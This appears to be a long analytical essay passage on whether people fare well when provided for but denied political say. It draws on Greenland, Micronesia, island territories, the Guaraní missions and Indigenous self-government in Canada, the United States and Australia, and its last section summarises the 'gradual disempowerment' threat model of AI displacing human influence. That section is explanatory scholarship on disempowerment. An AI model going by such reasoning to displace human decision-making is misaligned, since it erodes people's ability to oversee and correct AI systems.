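Suicide rates in Greenland were very low in the colonial period, when Greenlanders had the least political say. They rose after Greenlanders gained seats in parliament, and more than doubled between the late 1970s and the late 1980s, when Greenlanders were beginning to govern themselves. If a lack of political say had driven people to suicide, rates should have been high in the colonial period.

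The peak in suicides after home rule is weaker evidence against exclusion as a cause than it looks, because childhood conditions may matter more than who governs at the time of death. A man born in 1965 who killed himself in 1987 was already 14 when home rule began. Bjerregaard and Larsen found the highest rates among young adults born in the 1960s, who had grown up during the Danish programme. People born in the 1990s grew up entirely under home rule, and their rates have been lower but still very high. If exclusion did cause the harm, recovery was not quick after it ended.

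Regional differences in suicide rates suggest that the pace of change and living conditions mattered. Development began in the capital, Nuuk, where suicide peaked in the early 1980s and then fell. It came later to East and North Greenland, which remain poorer and have had the highest rates since 1985. These regions all had the same government, so its legal status can't explain the differences between them.

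Political influence may still have varied between regions. People in East Greenland and the far north could not elect members of the provincial council until 1961, and home rule mostly moved power from Copenhagen to Nuuk. Binachon (2021), in *The Continuing Effects of Colonisation in Avanersuaq*, argues that both Danish and Greenlandic authorities have excluded the Inughuit, the people of the far north-west, from policy-making. Greenland's own government also continued to concentrate people in towns, according to Christensen and Arnfjord. A hunter in a village losing its services may have felt no more powerful in 1990 than in 1960. (Research on First Nations in Canada tests the effect of local control more directly.)

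Surveys of individuals link suicidal thoughts to childhood experiences. *Health Aspects of Colonization and the Post-Colonial Period in Greenland* (Bjerregaard and Larsen, 2016) reports a 2014 survey of Inuit adults. Among men who had been sexually abused as children, 24% had seriously considered suicide in the past year, compared with 9% of other men. The figures for women were 18% and 6%. Men who had often seen alcohol problems at home were also at much higher risk, even after adjustment for abuse.

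Danish colonial authorities barred most Greenlanders from buying alcohol until the end of 1954, a rule Greenlanders resented as discrimination. Consumption later overtook Denmark's and, apart from a brief period of restrictions, kept rising until 1987. More than 60% of survey participants born between 1965 and 1995 remembered some alcohol problems in their childhood home. Paternalism may have protected Greenlanders from alcohol, but it left them with no experience of handling it when the ban ended.

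Exclusion could have led to suicide through alcohol and abuse, so these are not necessarily competing explanations. A man who lost his role as a hunter, watched Danes take the skilled jobs and had no say in any of it may have begun to drink, and his children may have suffered as a result. But loss of work and status could have had the same effects without any loss of political power. Bjerregaard and Larsen did not ask about discrimination, and they admit that they could only infer a link between colonial stress and childhood conditions.

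*Suicide* (2006), an earlier study by Bjerregaard and Lynge, found that suicide was correlated with several aspects of modernisation but that it was hard to identify a cause among them. It concluded that the whole "modernization package" should be regarded as the risk factor. In barely twenty years, most Greenlanders experienced new towns, new work, wages, alcohol, Danish schooling and a large influx of foreigners, with little say in these changes. Greenland shows that generous provision doesn't prevent severe distress, but we can't tell from this case how Greenlanders would have fared if they had controlled the same changes, or if Denmark had made them over a century.

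### How benign was the provider?

Bjerregaard and Larsen (2016) described the colonisation of Greenland as "relatively benign". Settlers did not take over the land, the language survived, and Denmark handed over power peacefully. But this description leaves out some serious abuses, which make Greenland an unclear case of a kind ruler providing for a people. In 1953 Danish authorities moved the Inughuit from their homes at Uummannaq, beside an American air base, to Qaanaaq, where the hunting was poorer. In 1999 a Danish court ruled that the authorities had forced them to leave, and awarded each of them only 15,000 kroner (about €2,000), according to Cardiff University's *The 'Greenland card'*.

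The largest known abuse took place in the health service, which had also done much good. From the 1960s, doctors fitted Greenlandic women and girls with contraceptive coils to bring down the birth rate. *Repairing and Re-pairing* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) summarises the findings of the official inquiry, *Uvildig udredning af antikonceptionspraksis i Kalaallit Nunaat i perioden 1960-1991* (Jensen, Jensen and colleagues, 2025). By the end of 1970, at least 4,070 women and girls had received a coil, roughly half of those of childbearing age. The youngest were 12. The inquiry heard from 354 women, most of whom said they had never agreed to the procedure.

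The success of Danish provision probably contributed to the policy. Deaths fell and births rose, so natural population growth increased from 1.6% a year in 1950 to 3.7% in 1958. By 1960 officials had added population growth to the problems a planning committee was to consider. A provider that pays for everyone's housing, schooling and healthcare has a financial interest in the size of the population. Greenlandic women could not make the health service put their wishes before that interest.

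Having a vote doesn't reliably prevent such abuse either. Danish authorities sterilised about 11,000 people in Denmark itself between 1929 and 1967, many of them people with intellectual disabilities living in institutions. Like the Greenlandic women fitted with coils, they were a small minority in a democracy and depended on officials who thought they knew best. The coils also took away women's control over their own bodies, so the harm they did is weak evidence about the value of a political say by itself.

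Having a political say did help the women get redress. Copenhagen ran Greenland's healthcare until 1992, but Greenland's own government later commissioned the inquiry jointly with Denmark's. In September 2025 the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, apologised in Nuuk for what Denmark had done to the women "because you were Greenlanders", according to the BBC's *Greenland contraception scandal victims hear Danish PM's emotional apology* (2025). The Danish parliament approved compensation on 27 August 2026, according to All Things Nordic's *Denmark Approved Compensation for Greenlandic Women Subjected to Contraception Without Consent* (2026). The compensation is about C$64,000 for each woman, according to Baker's *Denmark passes compensation bill for thousands of Inuit in Greenland* (2026). Qarsoq Høegh-Dam, one of Greenland's two members of the Danish parliament, objected that some women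 had died while waiting for it.

Experts appointed by Greenland's government disagreed about whether the policy could amount to genocide. Two rejected the idea, and two thought only a court with access to all the evidence could decide. Nobody in this dispute denies that the policy violated women's rights, so calling the provider "benign" now requires heavy qualification.

### Micronesia under American trusteeship

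After the Second World War, the United States took charge of more than 2,000 small islands in the western Pacific as a United Nations trust territory. It spent little on them at first. In 1963 a commission appointed by President Kennedy recommended much higher spending, partly so that the islanders would vote for a permanent tie to the United States. The yearly American subsidy grew from under $7 million in the early 1960s to about $60 million in the early 1970s. Much of it paid for schools, clinics and the salaries of islanders who worked for the government, which became by far the largest employer.

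Suicide then spread among young people, as it had begun to do in Greenland. In the mid-1960s every island group on record had fewer than 10 suicides a year per 100,000 people, but by the early 1980s the rates ranged from about 11 to 60. Most of the dead were boys and young men. In Truk (now Chuuk), suicide had become the leading cause of death among males aged 15 to 30 by the mid-1970s, according to a paper by the Jesuit historian Francis Hezel published by MicSem, the research institute he led. Many of those who died had quarrelled with their families. In a case considered typical, a seventeen-year-old who killed himself had injured his younger brother in a fight and had often complained that his family did not love him.

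When MicSem held a conference on young people in 1977, participants first offered the familiar explanations of alcohol, joblessness, school failure and boredom. Hezel looked for a cause behind these, and argued that the cash economy had changed the extended family. A Trukese father had once depended on land controlled by his wider kin, who shared responsibility for his children and could step in when he quarrelled with them. With a government salary, he could feed his household without his kin. This gave him more authority over his sons, who could no longer rely on their uncles to take their side.

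The anthropologist Donald Rubinstein put more weight on how boys grew up. In *Suicide in Micronesia and Samoa* (1992), his critique of the competing explanations, he examined Hezel's early account of the loss of traditional family functions. In a later article (1995), he linked the epidemic to changes in how adolescents found a place in society. Boys used to sleep in communal men's houses and spend their teenage years working with many older male relatives. Once these arrangements faded, a boy depended much more on his parents' approval, and a harsh word from his father could feel like total rejection.

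Provision is important in both explanations, but neither depends on a lack of political power. A salary would loosen a father's ties to his kin even if islanders had voted for the budget that paid it. The outer islands of Yap were also under American rule, but they had the lowest rates, and traditional life had changed least there.

The timing doesn't fit political exclusion well either. The Congress of Micronesia, a territory-wide elected legislature, first met in 1965, and Hezel recalls in *Suicide in FSM* (2017) that self-determination seemed close then. The suicide epidemic grew over the next two decades, as islanders gained more control over their government. Samoa, independent since 1962, had a youth suicide epidemic too. In Guam, which is still an American territory, the suicide rate rose from about 6 per 100,000 in the 1950s and 1960s to 22 in the 1990s. Young people suffered in places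 with very different amounts of self-government, which suggests that rapid social change did more harm than political exclusion.

### Wind and income

Some evidence suggests that longer colonial rule left islands better off. *Colonialism and Modern Income* (2009), by the economists James Feyrer and Bruce Sacerdote, compared about eighty islands in the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans. Each extra century as a colony was associated with about 40% higher income per person today and 2.6 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births.

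Europeans may have colonised the most promising islands first, which would make colonial rule look more beneficial than it was. Feyrer and Sacerdote therefore used prevailing winds. Europeans tended to colonise islands earlier if sailing ships could reach them easily, but wind should have little direct effect on incomes in an age of engines and aircraft. They used wind to predict how long each island had been a colony, and found that islands with longer predicted colonial rule had higher incomes. They also found that years under colonial rule after 1700 were more beneficial than earlier ones, and that an island's history of democratic institutions did not predict its income.

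The method assumes that wind affected modern income only through the length of colonial rule. Islands that were easy to reach by ship could also have received more trade, migrants and disease, whoever governed them. All the islands in the study were colonies at some point, so the results can't show how any of them would have fared without colonisation. Islands that are still territories have had more colonial years and often receive large subsidies, which could explain part of the link between the length of colonial rule and income.

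More importantly, income per person today covers only the current population, so a rich island may be one whose original people did not survive colonial rule. On many Caribbean islands, conquest, forced labour and disease killed almost all the original inhabitants within a few generations, and colonists replaced them with enslaved Africans. On Guam, fewer than 5,000 Chamorros remained by 1710, four decades after Spanish missionaries arrived. The estimate describes what colonial rule did for places, so it can't show whether that rule was good for the people who lived under it.

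### Territories that could leave

Comparisons of small islands today also favour those that never became independent. The economist Jerome McElroy and his colleagues repeatedly found that island territories had higher incomes and longer lives than sovereign island states. Martinique, which is part of France, lies between Dominica and St Lucia, both independent. Life expectancy there is about 82, roughly ten years longer than in its neighbours.

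Territories are not a random sample of islands, because larger countries may have kept the more valuable ones, and residents of poor islands may have had less to lose from independence. The Comoros, off East Africa, provide a closer comparison. In a 1974 vote, three of the four islands overwhelmingly chose independence from France, while Mayotte chose to stay. Incomes in Mayotte are now several times higher than on the other three islands, and many Comorians risk their lives in small boats to get there. Mayotte is still by far the poorest part of France, however. Its people also had different political loyalties from their neighbours before the vote.

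The people of these territories have some political power. Martinique elects its own assembly and sends members to the French parliament. Its residents can move to Paris and vote there, and in 2010 nearly four-fifths of those who voted rejected greater autonomy. Bermuda already ran most of its own affairs in 1995, when almost three-quarters of its voters rejected independence from Britain. Unlike the subjects of Pettit's potentate, these people have a say over whether the arrangement continues and can threaten to end it if the provider neglects them.

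Tokelau, three Pacific atolls with about 1,500 people, shows how complicated consent can be. New Zealand pays for most of its public services, but village councils run daily life. In 2006 Tokelauans voted on becoming self-governing in free association with New Zealand, which would have let them keep their New Zealand citizenship and continue to receive aid. About 60% voted in favour, as did 64% in a second vote in 2007. Both votes failed because Tokelau's own assembly had required a two-thirds majority. The second fell short by 16 votes.

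One could say that Tokelau chose to remain a territory or that a minority kept it one. Either way, Tokelauans set the threshold themselves and already governed their villages, so the result can't show that people are content to have no power. It does suggest that some voters worried New Zealand might stop paying if the formal tie changed, despite its promise to continue. They thought provision would be safer with less sovereignty, the opposite of what a simple version of the durability claim predicts. But they relied on citizenship of a democracy and its legal obligations, and few colonial subjects had either.

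Consent is also harder to judge where settlers are part of the electorate. New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, rejected independence in 2018 and 2020 by fairly small margins. Most of its Indigenous Kanak people wanted independence, but they make up only about two-fifths of the population, largely because of earlier immigration they had no power to prevent. Most Kanaks boycotted a third vote in 2021, in which 96.5% voted to stay part of France.

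Greenland is now in a similar position to these territories. Its people have had a legal right to become independent since 2009, and Denmark still pays a subsidy equal to about a quarter of the economy (26% in 2013). In a January 2025 Verian poll, 56% said they would vote for independence, but 45% did not want it if it lowered their standard of living. Many people therefore value both self-government and provision, and would trade some of one for enough of the other.

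### The Guaraní missions

The Jesuits, a Catholic religious order, began providing for the Guaraní much earlier. From 1609 they gathered Guaraní people into mission towns in what are now Paraguay, Argentina and Brazil. There were eventually thirty towns, each usually with two priests and several thousand Guaraní. Mill cited the Jesuits of Paraguay as an example of a government of "leading-strings", the straps once used to hold up children learning to walk. He thought such a government acceptable only as a way of training people to do without it.

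Guaraní families had their own plots and also worked on communal land, whose produce supported widows, orphans and the sick. Residents received meat, cloth and *yerba mate*, a stimulating tea. Bells marked the times for prayer, work and meals, and overseers whipped people who broke the rules. Each town had a council of Guaraní officials, but the priests approved its members and could overrule it. Much of this routine resembled life in Goffman's total institutions, except that people lived with their families.

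Many Guaraní had joined the missions for protection from slave raiders from São Paulo, who were seizing people by the thousand, and from Spanish colonists, who demanded forced labour. The missions armed their residents, who defeated a large slaving expedition at Mbororé in 1641. Their militias gave them more power than most colonial subjects had.

The Jesuits' power over the Guaraní had limits. In 1750 Spain agreed to give Portugal the land of seven missions and ordered nearly 30,000 Guaraní to leave. Many refused, even though senior Jesuits told them to obey. Spanish and Portuguese troops crushed the rebellion in 1756, killing about 1,500 Guaraní in one battle. The Guaraní resisted after more than a century of paternal government, which Mill's argument might suggest would have made them passive.

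Provision did not protect them from disease either, and crowded towns probably helped it spread. The missions' population fell from about 141,000 in 1732 to about 74,000 in 1740, mainly because of epidemics, but also because of famine and flight. It had partly recovered by 1767, when the king of Spain expelled the Jesuits from his empire for political reasons that did not involve the Guaraní. Royal administrators and other priests took over the following year. By the early nineteenth century, the population had fallen from about 89,000 to about 45,000, and many of the towns were in ruins.

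Historians disagree about what destroyed the missions. Robert Cunninghame Graham's *A Vanished Arcadia* (1901) portrayed the Jesuits as kind protectors and blamed the greedy officials who replaced them. The Spanish officer Félix de Azara, who visited in the late eighteenth century, thought the Jesuits had kept the Guaraní in permanent childhood, leaving them unable to manage on their own. If he was right, the missions failed because the Guaraní had become dependent on the Jesuits, and the expulsion only exposed this.

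More recent work gives the Guaraní a larger part in events. Barbara Ganson, in *The Guaraní under Spanish Rule in the Río de la Plata* (2003), shows that many left for towns and ranches, where they found work as artisans and labourers. Some of the population decline therefore came from people choosing another life, which is hard to reconcile with helplessness. Julia Sarreal, in *The Guaraní and Their Missions* (2014), argues that the communal economy did not collapse at once. One mission profited for years from selling cattle hides. But administrators mismanaged the towns and provided less, so residents had less reason to stay and work, and each departure left fewer people to support the rest.

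On either modern account, the Guaraní could leave a failing provider but could not replace or improve it. This supports the durability claim, though disease had done even more damage under the Jesuits.

The missions seem to have had lasting benefits. The economist Felipe Valencia Caicedo, in *The Mission* (2019), found that people living near former Jesuit missions today have 10% to 15% more schooling and incomes about 10% higher than people farther away. He found no similar benefit near sites the Jesuits had abandoned early or near missions run by Franciscans, who put less emphasis on education and technical training, so good land is an unlikely explanation. But many of the people who live near the former Jesuit missions now descend from later European immigrants rather than from the Guaraní who built the towns.

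## Indigenous peoples under state wardship and after regaining self-government

The Jesuits managed the Guaraní's affairs as a religious duty. Governments in the United States and Australia later claimed a similar legal power over Indigenous peoples. *Wardship* means treating a whole people as legal dependants whose affairs the state manages. States usually provided badly for their wards, so these cases show the effects of exclusion combined with poverty and are poor evidence about abundance. They are useful because researchers can compare communities that regained control of their affairs in the late twentieth century with nearby communities that did not.

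### Wards without a hearing

In the 1820s the Cherokee had a written constitution, courts and a newspaper. Georgia wanted their land and passed laws to abolish their government, so the Cherokee asked the US Supreme Court to block them. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Chief Justice John Marshall held that the Court could not hear the case because the Cherokee were not a foreign state. He described tribes as "domestic dependent nations" whose relation to the United States "resembles that of a ward to his guardian". A year later the Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. The federal government still forced about 16,000 Cherokee to move west, and perhaps 4,000 died.

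Later judges took Marshall's comparison of tribes to wards more literally. In *United States v. Kagama* (1886), the Court upheld Congress's power to punish crimes between Indians on reservations. It reasoned that the tribes were wards, "dependent largely for their daily food; dependent for their political rights". The government had caused much of this dependence by taking the land that had fed the tribes.

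Adults today get a hearing on whether they can make decisions before a court appoints a guardian. The United States treated the Cherokee as wards without such a hearing, even though they were running their own courts at the time. It also stood to gain from taking their land.

In Australia's Northern Territory, an official called the Chief Protector was the legal guardian of every Aboriginal child from 1911, even if the parents were alive. A law that took effect in 1957 did not mention race, but it let officials declare anyone a ward who seemed to need special care, except people entitled to vote. Few Aboriginal people could vote, so officials were able to make wards of more than 15,000, nearly everyone of full Aboriginal descent in the Territory. They could decide where wards lived, manage their property and forbid them to marry non-wards. Officials did not make the well-known painter Albert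 Namatjira a ward, but in 1958 a court sentenced him to prison for supplying alcohol to a fellow artist who was one. The law lasted until 1964.

Wards in the United States and Australia got little in return. From 1893, American officials could withhold rations from parents who kept their children out of school. Downsizing Government's *Indian Lands, Indian Subsidies, and the Bureau of Indian Affairs* describes a 1928 report by a task force under Lewis Meriam, which detailed the failure of federal policy. The task force found that government boarding schools spent about eleven cents a day on food for each child. In the Northern Territory, staff on government settlements fed many wards in communal dining halls, but babies there died far more often than white Australian babies.

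The American government was also a careless trustee. It collected rent on land it held for individual Indians, but kept such poor records that it could not establish how much it owed them. In 2009 it agreed to pay $3.4 billion to settle a lawsuit that Elouise Cobell, a Blackfeet banker, had filed in 1996.

Ending wardship did not always give people control. The United States ended federal recognition of more than 100 tribes between 1953 and 1968, according to Downsizing Government. One was the Menominee of Wisconsin, who had a profitable forest and sawmill. After they lost their status in 1961, their hospital closed and their county became the poorest in the state. They campaigned to get their status back, and Congress restored it in 1973. The Menominee had lost federal guardianship, federal services and much of their own government together, so we can't tell which loss did the most harm.

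### Youth suicide in British Columbia

Canada's Indian Act of 1876 put federal agents in charge of reserves. Until 1951 the law banned important ceremonies, and for over two decades it barred people from raising money to pursue land claims. Since then, Indigenous communities have regained control at very different speeds.

In 1998 the psychologists Chandler and Lalonde published *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations*, which used these differences to study suicide among people aged 15 to 24. The study covered all 196 First Nations communities, or "bands", in British Columbia between 1987 and 1992. The suicide rate among young Indigenous people was 108 per 100,000 a year, compared with 24 among all young people in the province. The psychologists checked each band for six markers of what they called "cultural continuity".

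| Marker | Youth suicides per 100,000 a year where present | Where absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-government | 18.2 | 121.0 |
| Most children attend a school the band runs | 71.1 | 116.2 |
| Early efforts to claim traditional land | 86.8 | 147.3 |
| Some control over health services | 89.0 | 125.1 |
| Control over police and fire services | 99.0 | 123.7 |
| A building for cultural use | 99.4 | 128.7 |

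Youth suicide rates tended to fall as the number of markers rose. Bands with none of the markers had a rate of 137.5, and bands with all six had no youth suicides.

The difference for self-government is enormous, but it depends on very few deaths. Only 2,201 of the 17,902 young people lived in self-governing communities. Over five years, the period Chandler and Lalonde used to calculate their rates, 18.2 per 100,000 a year comes to two deaths:

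2,201 × 5 × 18.2 / 100,000 = 2.0

At the other communities' rate of 121.0, the same calculation gives 13.3 expected deaths, but only two young people died. If the deaths were independent, two or fewer would occur by chance about one time in 6,000.

But suicides among young people are often not independent, because one death can prompt others among friends. If they came in groups of three, one would expect four or five groups in the self-governing communities, and chance would produce one group or none about one time in fifteen. Chandler and Lalonde argue that tests of chance don't apply because they counted every death in the province rather than a sample. However, even a complete count depends partly on luck, such as whether a relative comes home in time to save someone.

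The absence of youth suicides in bands with all six markers is even weaker evidence. Those bands are a subset of the self-governing ones, and Chandler and Lalonde don't report how many young people lived in them. If there were 500, we would expect about three suicides at the other communities' rate, and chance alone would produce none about one time in twenty.

### How uneven was the risk?

Chandler and Lalonde also stress that 111 of the 196 bands had no youth suicides. This is not strong evidence that some communities were protected, because most bands were tiny. If chance alone had distributed the 97 deaths among 196 bands of equal size, about 119 would have had none. Two deaths among eleven young people would produce the highest rate in any band, 3,636 per 100,000.

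In a later chapter, *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada's First Nations*, Chandler and Lalonde say that more than 90% of these suicides occurred in less than 10% of the bands. Their earlier figures rule this out. If 111 bands had no deaths, 85 had at least one, so the 19 worst-affected bands, just under 10% of the total, could account for at most 31 of the 97 deaths, or about a third.

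There is better evidence that risk really differed between communities. The bands belong to 29 tribal councils, six of which had no youth suicides. If the councils were equal in size, chance would leave only about one without a suicide, though some are small. More importantly, Chandler and Lalonde found that mostly the same communities had high rates or no suicides from 1993 to 2000 as in the earlier period, which chance can't easily explain.

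The second study also found that each of the six markers was associated with a lower suicide rate. Chandler and Lalonde added two more markers, a majority of women on the band council and control over child and family services, and found no suicides in communities with all eight. The replication makes it less likely that the original result was a fluke, but it doesn't show whether the markers reduce suicide. A community with little violence or addiction may find it easier to run a school and to negotiate with governments for years, and would probably have had few suicides in both periods anyway.

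The measure of self-government makes this problem worse. Sechelt was the only band in the province with a formal self-government agreement during the first study, and it was far too small to have 2,201 young people. Most of them must have lived in communities with some lesser or later form of self-government. If success in negotiations after 1992 counted, the measure may partly reflect how well a community was already doing.

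Poverty does not seem to explain the differences in suicide rates between communities. Chandler and Lalonde combined six measures, including crowding, unemployment and schooling, and found a correlation of 0.11 with suicide, too small to distinguish from zero. But nearly all the communities were poor, so the result can't show how much suicide would fall if a provider made them rich.

### Culture or control

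Chandler and Lalonde chose their markers to test a theory about identity. In their earlier research, most actively suicidal teenagers could give no reason for thinking they remained the same person over time. The researchers argued that young people who lose this sense of continuity stop caring about their future, and that a community can protect them by keeping its culture alive.

However, most of the markers concern who runs things. Oster, Grier and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations*, suggest that the markers may partly measure local autonomy. The table fits this reading, since suicide rates were 85% lower in communities with self-government but only 23% lower in those with a cultural building. But a building is a crude measure of culture, and a better measure, knowledge of the language, supports a role for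 culture. Oster and colleagues cite a 2007 update by Chandler and Lalonde in which youth suicide was six times lower in communities where more than half the members knew their Indigenous language.

Oster and colleagues found a similar pattern for diabetes in 31 Alberta communities, where prevalence ranged from 1.2% to 18.3%. Diabetes was less common where more people knew their Indigenous language, even after the researchers adjusted for social and economic conditions. Many of the Cree and Blackfoot leaders they interviewed said that self-determination was worth little unless it grew out of their culture.

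This distinction matters for the sufficiency view because a considerate provider could pay for language teaching without giving up any power. People might do well under such a provider if language protects them, but they would not if control does.

### Canadian communities before and after agreements

Researchers can deal with some of these problems by following communities as their powers change, as the economists Krishna and Ravi Pendakur did with Canadian census data. Their method is known as *difference in differences*. If average income rises from $30,000 to $40,000 in a community that signs an agreement, and from $30,000 to $36,000 in communities without one, the estimated effect of the agreement is the extra $4,000. A community's lasting advantages, such as a mine or a nearby city, don't affect the estimate because the method measures each community's change from its own starting point.

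*An Analysis of the Socio-economic Outcomes of Aboriginal Peoples* (Pendakur and Pendakur, 2015) compared several kinds of agreement. A *self-government agreement* gives a community power to make laws and run services. A *comprehensive land claims agreement* settles rights to land and usually also brings money. Under opt-in laws, a band can take over land management or collect property tax without negotiating a full agreement. The table shows the estimated effects of the first two on Indigenous residents.

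| Outcome | Self-government | Land claims agreement only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual income, men | +13% | +23% |
| Individual income, women | No clear change | +36% |
| Household income | No clear change | +27% to 28% |
| Household income from government benefits | −9% for women, no clear change for men | +57% to 60% |
| Crowded housing | −3% to −5% | −2% for men, no clear change for women |
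| Community wellbeing index (0–100) | +5 points | +3 points |

The index combines income, education, housing and employment, so it doesn't measure how people feel. In 2011 First Nations communities averaged 59 points and non-Indigenous communities 79, so a five-point gain would close a quarter of the gap.

Pendakur and Pendakur (2021), in *The Impact of Self-Government, Comprehensive Land Claims, and Opt-In Arrangements*, added data from the 2016 census. Average household income rose by more than C$10,000, or about 28%, in communities that gained a land claims agreement, but did not rise with other types of agreement. Inequality fell most where communities gained self-government or took over land management. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 100 (one household has all the income), fell by 2.0 to 3.5 points in those communities, compared with 1.2 points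 for land claims alone.

The agreements in the 2015 study don't clearly show that land and money make people richer while control makes them more equal, because land and money often came with control. Of the 15 self-government agreements, 12 came with a land claim. Three of the six agreements in the land claims group predate the first census in the data, so there is no earlier data to compare them with. The other three cover 40 communities, 31 of them in Nunavut, an Arctic region where most people are Inuit. Nunavut became a separate territory in 1999 and elects its own government, so much of the apparent effect of land and money without self-government comes from a place that gained a great deal of self-government.

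Nunavut also shows that political control may not reduce suicide quickly. Its suicide rate has remained roughly ten times Canada's since 1999, and Greenland's stayed high after home rule.

The Pendakurs also acknowledge that their method would overstate the agreements' effect on income if communities whose incomes were already growing faster were more likely to get agreements.

### What self-government was like

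Indigenous and Northern Affairs Canada's *Evaluation of the Impacts of Self-Government Agreements* (2016) drew on 43 interviews and the 2015 study, which the department had commissioned. Indigenous representatives were proud of electing their own governments and making their own decisions. But the evaluators held no group discussions with ordinary residents, so this is mostly the view of people who personally gained power.

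One of the communities, Tsawwassen First Nation near Vancouver, opened its free daycare to all members' children, whereas federal money had covered only those registered under the Indian Act. An official reported being able to run any programme, after years of repeating whatever the fixed budget allowed. Tsawwassen's leaders considered federal funding too low, so they leased land for housing and businesses to pay for more services. Most First Nations don't have land beside a large city.

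Carcross/Tagish First Nation in the Yukon had a harder time. Its government could not afford enough staff for its new responsibilities, and only 15 to 20 of the 200 members of its largest clan attended clan meetings. In 2015 a dispute partly over its efforts to move people off social assistance ended with protesters barricading its offices. Most people still did not take part in self-government, but they could replace a government that angered them.

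Several Indigenous governments were reluctant to take over services that Ottawa had underfunded for years. A community that takes over a failing clinic without the money to repair it gains only nominal control and may be blamed for the clinic's problems.

### Federal oversight on American reservations

In 1934, the Indian Reorganization Act invited American tribes to vote on a new system. About two-thirds of reservations accepted it, adopting tribal governments and becoming eligible for development programmes run by the Bureau of Indian Affairs, the agency that managed wardship. Tribes that refused had less access to federal resources but more autonomy. Comparing the two groups comes unusually close to comparing more provision with more control, though all the tribes remained under some federal supervision.

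Frye and Parker (2021), in *Indigenous Self-Governance and Development on American Indian Reservations*, found that income per person in 2016 was 12% to 15% higher on the more autonomous reservations, even after adjusting for income in the 1930s. Outcomes also varied more among these reservations, and some did very badly. Federal oversight seems to have protected a few tribes from the worst outcomes while holding most tribes back.

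The Hoover Institution's *Self-Governance Increased Long-Run Income Growth on American Indian Reservations* (2022), a summary of the research, suggests how this happened. From the 1930s to the 1970s, the Bureau was involved in 42% more projects on reservations that had accepted the Act, and its staff treated the new tribal governments as merely advisory. Most of the income gap appeared before 1980, and the gap grew more slowly once federal policy began to favour self-government for all tribes, which makes it more likely that oversight caused the gap.

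Tribes that rejected the Act may already have had stronger leaders or better prospects. To reduce this problem, Frye and Parker looked separately at close votes, where a few families could have changed the result. Their appendix gives average incomes of $16,566 for tribes that narrowly rejected the Act and $14,078 for those that narrowly accepted it. The difference is $2,488, but the appendix lists it as $2,846, so one of the figures is probably a misprint. With a standard error of $1,346, the larger difference would be statistically significant and the smaller one would fall just short. The close votes therefore support the main finding but are not conclusive.

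Stephen Cornell and Joseph Kalt, who founded a Harvard research project on tribal economies, reached similar conclusions by comparing individual tribes. They argue that tribes prosper when they have real power over their affairs, capable institutions, and a form of government that fits their own ideas about authority. Indigenous and Northern Affairs Canada quotes Cornell as saying that tribes with power and good government but few other assets get further than tribes with ample assets but neither power nor good government. The third condition, cultural fit, helps explain why two tribes with similar constitutions can do very differently, but a researcher who already knows which tribe prospered can easily find such a fit.

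### Control without extra land or money

Incomes on reservations have risen since Congress began returning power to tribes in the 1970s. According to Equitable Growth's *Sovereignty and improved economic outcomes for American Indians*, real income per person almost doubled between 1990 and 2015. The Economic Policy Institute calls tribal self-government the only policy that "produces positive results". It also says that casinos paid for much of the development, so tribes often gained money and control together, as the Eastern Cherokee did.

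Jonathan Taylor and Joseph Kalt found in 2005 that real income per person rose during the 1990s by 36% on reservations with casinos and 21% on those without, compared with 11% nationally. Casinos evidently helped, but they can't fully explain the growth.

In tribal forestry, the management changed while the land stayed the same. Under a 1975 law, tribes can take over programmes that the Bureau of Indian Affairs runs for them, along with the federal money. In 1994 the economists Matthew Krepps and Richard Caves found that tribal forests were more productive, and their timber sold for higher prices, where tribal employees had replaced more of the Bureau's staff. This could be partly because better-organised tribes took over sooner, but the Bureau's staff also had less to gain from a good sale than the tribes, who owned the trees.

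Both studies measure income or efficiency. Australian research comes closer to showing how losing control affects people whose income stays the same. In 2007 the federal government began setting aside half of welfare payments in many Aboriginal communities of the Northern Territory for essentials such as food and rent, regardless of how well a family had managed its money. Mary-Alice Doyle, Stefanie Schurer and Sven Silburn used the policy's staggered rollout to study its effects. They found in 2022 that babies exposed to it before birth weighed about 85 grams less on average, although the policy was partly meant to ensure that children were well fed.

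The policy may have caused stress by taking away control, but it also confused people about how to access their money and disrupted the way families shared it. A better-run scheme might have done less harm. Either way, the officials who designed it misjudged its effects on the people it was supposed to help, who had no power to stop it.

Tribal self-government in the United States is not secure either, because Congress can still limit or abolish it by law. Cornell and Kalt (2010), in *American Indian Self-Determination*, analysed thousands of sponsorships of federal bills since 1970 and found that Republican support for self-determination had fallen sharply since the late 1990s. Kalt (2022) describes continuing attempts to take away tribes' political rights, which he says draw on stereotypes of Indians as permanently poor and dependent. Tribes now have lawyers, businesses and voters to help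 them resist. Most tribes had far fewer of these in the 1950s, when Congress last tried to abolish their governments.

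## Views on AI futures in which people are cared for but do not decide

Some writers on AI expect that as machines take over paid work, ordinary people everywhere will lose the kind of bargaining power that American tribes have gained, even if nobody intends this. Others think most people have never had much influence and could live very well without it.

### Why institutions serve people now

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well largely because they depend on people. Voting, strikes and boycotts also help, but this dependence may matter more. It is easy to overlook because no society has ever been able to run without people.

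In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies need workers, and because workers spend their wages, companies make what workers want. If AI systems did the work more cheaply, most people would lose their wages and, without large-scale redistribution, their influence as customers. Companies could not easily avoid using AI, because one that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to faster rivals.

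States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this need pushed governments to build schools and extend political rights. It also restrains dictators, whose police and soldiers may refuse to fire on their neighbours. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Robert Wiblin in an interview, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." A state that taxed AI companies and automated its security forces would no longer be restrained by its need for taxpayers and soldiers.

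The argument about culture is evolutionary. Ideas spread from person to person, so an ideology that ruined its believers tended to die out when their community lost ground to others. This limited how harmful a successful ideology could be. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most ideas, an ideology could spread without healthy believers.

People could lose the power to decide even if no AI system wants power, because each decision to hand over control can make sense to the person who makes it. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a hypothetical company board that tries to overrule its AI systems and sees the share price plummet because the AI had the better strategy.

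### Losing influence and losing a living

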